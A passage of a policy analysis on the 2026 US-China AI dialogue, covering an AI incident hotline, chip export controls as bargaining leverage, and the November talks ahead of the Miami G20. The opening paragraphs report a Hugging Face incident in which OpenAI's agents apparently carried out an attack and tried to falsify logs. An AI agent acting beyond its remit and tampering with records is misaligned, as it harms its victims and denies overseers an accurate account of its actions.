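The Hugging Face incident suggests that such silences would be common. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, so the American government could not have sent a notice before then. If Beijing knew that Washington could promptly warn it of only 20% of accidents, the estimated chance of an attack would stay almost unchanged without a notice, at about 27%. It would therefore help if the two governments told each other in advance how quickly their companies can detect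 an accident, which would reveal little about how to build a model.

American officials could make a notice more convincing by attaching records of what the agent did and what its developer had asked it to do. Because the Hugging Face agents tried to falsify logs, the records would have to come from systems that an agent cannot alter. The records might also reveal how a company builds and tests its models. Triolo thinks that the channel could be useful when tensions are high, but that its survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

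China-US Focus questioned the value of an AI incidents hotline in 2024 because earlier crisis channels between the two countries had worked badly. In February 2023, for example, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Military contacts have since improved. The two defence establishments held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, according to The Korea Times. A memorandum on preventing accidents has advanced slowly because American officials disagree about it.

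Companies can warn each other about a runaway AI agent without a treaty, and calling the victim directly would often be faster than sending a message through the two governments. The official channel lets a government give an assurance that no company can, that its armed forces and intelligence agencies are not behind an intrusion. It could also give the two countries' leaders a prepared way to speak before either orders a response.

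### Whether to trade chips for safety

American specialists disagree about whether Washington should use its chip controls as a bargaining tool. McGuire, who wants tighter controls alongside any dialogue, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the limited results of September may already be close to the most that current relations allow. He thinks cooperation is complicated because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He also sees the American lead as leverage. He told Politico, as reported by Domino Theory, that Washington could first work out the regulations it considers best and then press China to adopt them.

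Anthropic defended tight controls in a policy memo in May 2026. The company argued that if Chinese models catch up, developers in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe. Both governments may also be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the policy would also help its business. But the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which rivals may cut safety drastically when they learn they are close, gives its argument some independent support.

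Triolo replied that the memo doesn't explain how deeper safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage from harsher controls. He particularly objects to attributing China's progress to theft and loopholes, because he expects this to make technical dialogue harder. Chinese officials who hear that their country's achievements are stolen may well suspect that an American request for safety data is part of the same campaign. On 12 November, an editorial in China Daily, a state newspaper, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports, though it still supported the dialogue.

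Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact. He calls the controls an act of aggression and points out that they did not prevent China from building powerful AI. China might well want such a deal. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American chips will still provide about 65% of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Nearly half of that share would come from data centres abroad.

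Mallaby's bargain would be hard to enforce because the United States would be trading chips for promises about how Chinese companies train and release their models, and it has no reliable way to check most of those promises. China could count the chips it received and keep using them for years. Washington could deliver chips in small batches as China met each commitment, but someone would still have to verify that China had met it. A bargain limited to things outsiders can observe, such as publishing test results before a release, would be easier to enforce but worth fewer chips.

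The events of 2026 give each side some support. In January, four months before Xi agreed to the dialogue, the Trump administration approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. This timing fits Mallaby's view but doesn't show that the approval led to the dialogue. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen, so the new controls did not stop the presidents from meeting. But Triolo's warning was about technical dialogue, and a friendly summit is poor evidence about that. Better evidence would be whether Chinese technical experts attend later rounds and how much they are willing to share.

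Congress may take the decision away from the president. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged it to include export measures in the annual defence bill, according to HK01. They would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, give Congress a say over chip export licences, require advanced chips to be able to confirm their location, and press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. These measures would make Mallaby's bargain difficult even for an administration that wanted it, because a president can relax a regulation during a negotiation much more easily than a law.

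### The November round and the Miami summit

United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, a caption to Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month, so the presidents' meeting had not replaced it. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th or whether they agreed on a definition of an incident.

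Some of the specialists who spoke to VOA had modest hopes for the round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each side to explain which risks it saw and what it could do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later ones. Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump has ruled out global regulation, but each country could set such requirements for its own companies and tell the other what they are.

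The governments could test the channel through the joint or parallel scenario exercises Xiao suggests. Officials in both capitals could work through an invented accident, send each other a mock notice and time the reply. They would find out who answers, whether the notice makes sense in both languages and which details the recipient needs, without exposing a real model or admitting to a real failure.

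Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi will attend. The trade truce between their countries runs until 10 January 2027, and the two leaders did not extend it in Shenzhen. Within a week of Trump's return home, his administration proposed new tariffs of 20% on Chinese goods and threatened to raise them to 40% if trade negotiations failed. The officials who would conduct those negotiations are also responsible for the AI dialogue.
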